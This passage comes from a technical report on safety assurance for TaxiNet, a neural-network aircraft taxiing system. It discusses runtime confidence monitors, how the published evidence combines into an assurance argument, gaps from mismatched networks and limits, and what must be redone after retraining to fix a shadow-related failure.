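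Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated a running probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. Their statistical model uses the current picture, the network's recent estimates and a check for unusual images to predict two seconds ahead. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim that the aircraft is taxiing safely no longer holds. The system uses the result to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

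They tested the model with two networks in conditions that were new to both the networks and the model:

| Network and test conditions | Violations detected from the network's estimate alone | Violations detected by the model | False alarms by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Network A, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Network A, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
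| Network B, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Network B, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 20% |

In the last test, the network almost never detected that the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The model nearly always did, but it also raised an alarm in a fifth of the acceptable situations. These false alarms matter because an aircraft that stops on a runway may block another that is landing.

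The probability changes while the aircraft moves, but the written assurance case stays the same. Asaadi and colleagues think people should revise the argument between missions, because its purpose is to convince people. They left the use of the probability in these revisions to future work.

### The combined argument

Suppose a company wants to claim that an aircraft steered by TaxiNet will not leave the runway in daylight. The published results would support the claim as follows:

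| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that connects it to the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| The controller works if the estimates are correct | Fremont and colleagues' failed runs, repeated with true values | The simulated aircraft moves like the real one |
| Engineers know which conditions mislead the network, and exclude them | Fremont and colleagues' 4,000 runs | The list of conditions is complete, and simulated images resemble real ones |
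| In the remaining conditions, no picture sequence steers the aircraft off the runway | Katz and colleagues' proof | The generator covers everything the camera could record |
| Ordinary misreadings rarely add up to a dangerous error | Păsăreanu and colleagues' model | The test images are representative, and errors don't persist |
| If the network still goes wrong, a monitor stops the aircraft in time | Collins Aerospace's demonstration | At least one monitor is accurate, and stopping is safe |
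| The operator can tell when confidence has fallen | Asaadi and colleagues' running probability | The statistical model still fits the network in use |

The argument's more basic fault is that its evidence concerns different networks. The proof covers a network with 128 inputs, and nothing in it applies to Boeing's network, which has 216,000. The limits on distance from the centreline also differ. Fremont and colleagues used 1.5 metres, Asaadi and colleagues 2, Păsăreanu and colleagues 8, and Katz and colleagues 10. A low probability of straying 8 metres is no evidence that the aircraft meets Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. A company seeking approval would have to repeat all the work on one network with one set of limits.

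The claims also differ in importance. While satellite navigation is working, the aircraft's safety depends mainly on the monitor and the brakes, and the network's quality mostly determines how often the aircraft stops. Without satellite navigation, the argument depends far more on the network, and so on the assumption that simulated and generated pictures resemble real ones. That assumption has the least evidence behind it. The company could test it by driving the aircraft along real runways and comparing the network's errors there with its errors on simulated pictures of the same places.

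The argument also includes little about how the network finds the centreline. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin and Beyer Bruvik, 2026) proposes a way to fill this gap for a network that locates runways during landing. The method breaks the network's internal signals into interpretable parts and separates content from style. An assessor would then want to see that the network's predictions depend mostly on content. If a similar analysis of TaxiNet showed that its estimates depended heavily on lighting, engineers might suspect a problem with shadows before an aircraft left the centreline.

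### Retraining after the shadow failure

Suppose the company discovers the shadow problem after the network has been approved and is in service. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that in traditional assurance, having to update an argument after operation implies that it was invalid to begin with. That applies here, because the network already had the fault when it was approved. The company therefore has to correct both the network and the claim about daylight, and restrict afternoon taxiing in the meantime.

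Fremont and colleagues' retraining experiments show what the company might expect:

| Training images | Met the test | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Randomly chosen varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread varied conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on varied conditions removed the dependence on clouds and time of day without using more images. The network with extra images from the intersection did better there, but worse than the other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had scored 82 per cent, adding images of the intersection, and its score fell to 73 per cent. The company therefore has to repeat the whole set of tests after the repair, not just those on clear afternoons.

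Much of the other evidence also depends on the old network:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the controller with true values | Still valid |
| Simulation results | Repeat all the runs; the programs that create the scenarios can stay |
| Proof with generated pictures | Repeat, with a generator that can produce shadows |
| Error rates for each position and heading | Measure again, with new test images that include shadows |
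| Guard based on neuron values | Rebuild, because the neurons no longer mean the same |
| Satellite, inertial and conventional vision monitors | Still valid |
| Proofs about the contingency manager | Still valid if its specification stays the same |
| Check that an image resembles the training data | Rebuild, because the training data have changed |
| Running probability of being within 2 metres | Refit and test again |
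| Explanation that shadows cause the errors | Repeat the test with shadows on and off |

Repeating the simulations takes little time, since 4,000 runs of 30 seconds add up to 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Collecting real pictures with shadows in every relevant position would take much longer.

Scarbro and Mangal explain that changing the controller alters how often the aircraft visits each position, but not how often the network misreads a picture taken there. The table of error rates would still be valid, but the company would have to recalculate the probability of leaving the runway. Some other statistical guarantees can fail when the controller changes because they apply to the mix of positions in the original data.

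*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses TaxiNet as a case study for deriving the conditions that a network's estimates must satisfy for the rest of the system to be safe. As with the component contracts that Zheng and colleagues propose, this analysis would remain valid after retraining, so the company could keep more of its earlier work. It would still have to test the new network against the conditions.

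The approval would probably not extend automatically to the retrained network, because the authority approved a particular version of the software. Supporters of run-time assurance hope to change this. Collins Aerospace's 2020 presentation describes a goal for the ASTM standard that the FAA would accept the monitors as sufficient, so that a company could improve the function they supervise without recertifying the whole vehicle. Under such an approval, the company could install the retrained network without applying again, but it would still have to check how often the new network makes the monitor stop the aircraft on the runway.
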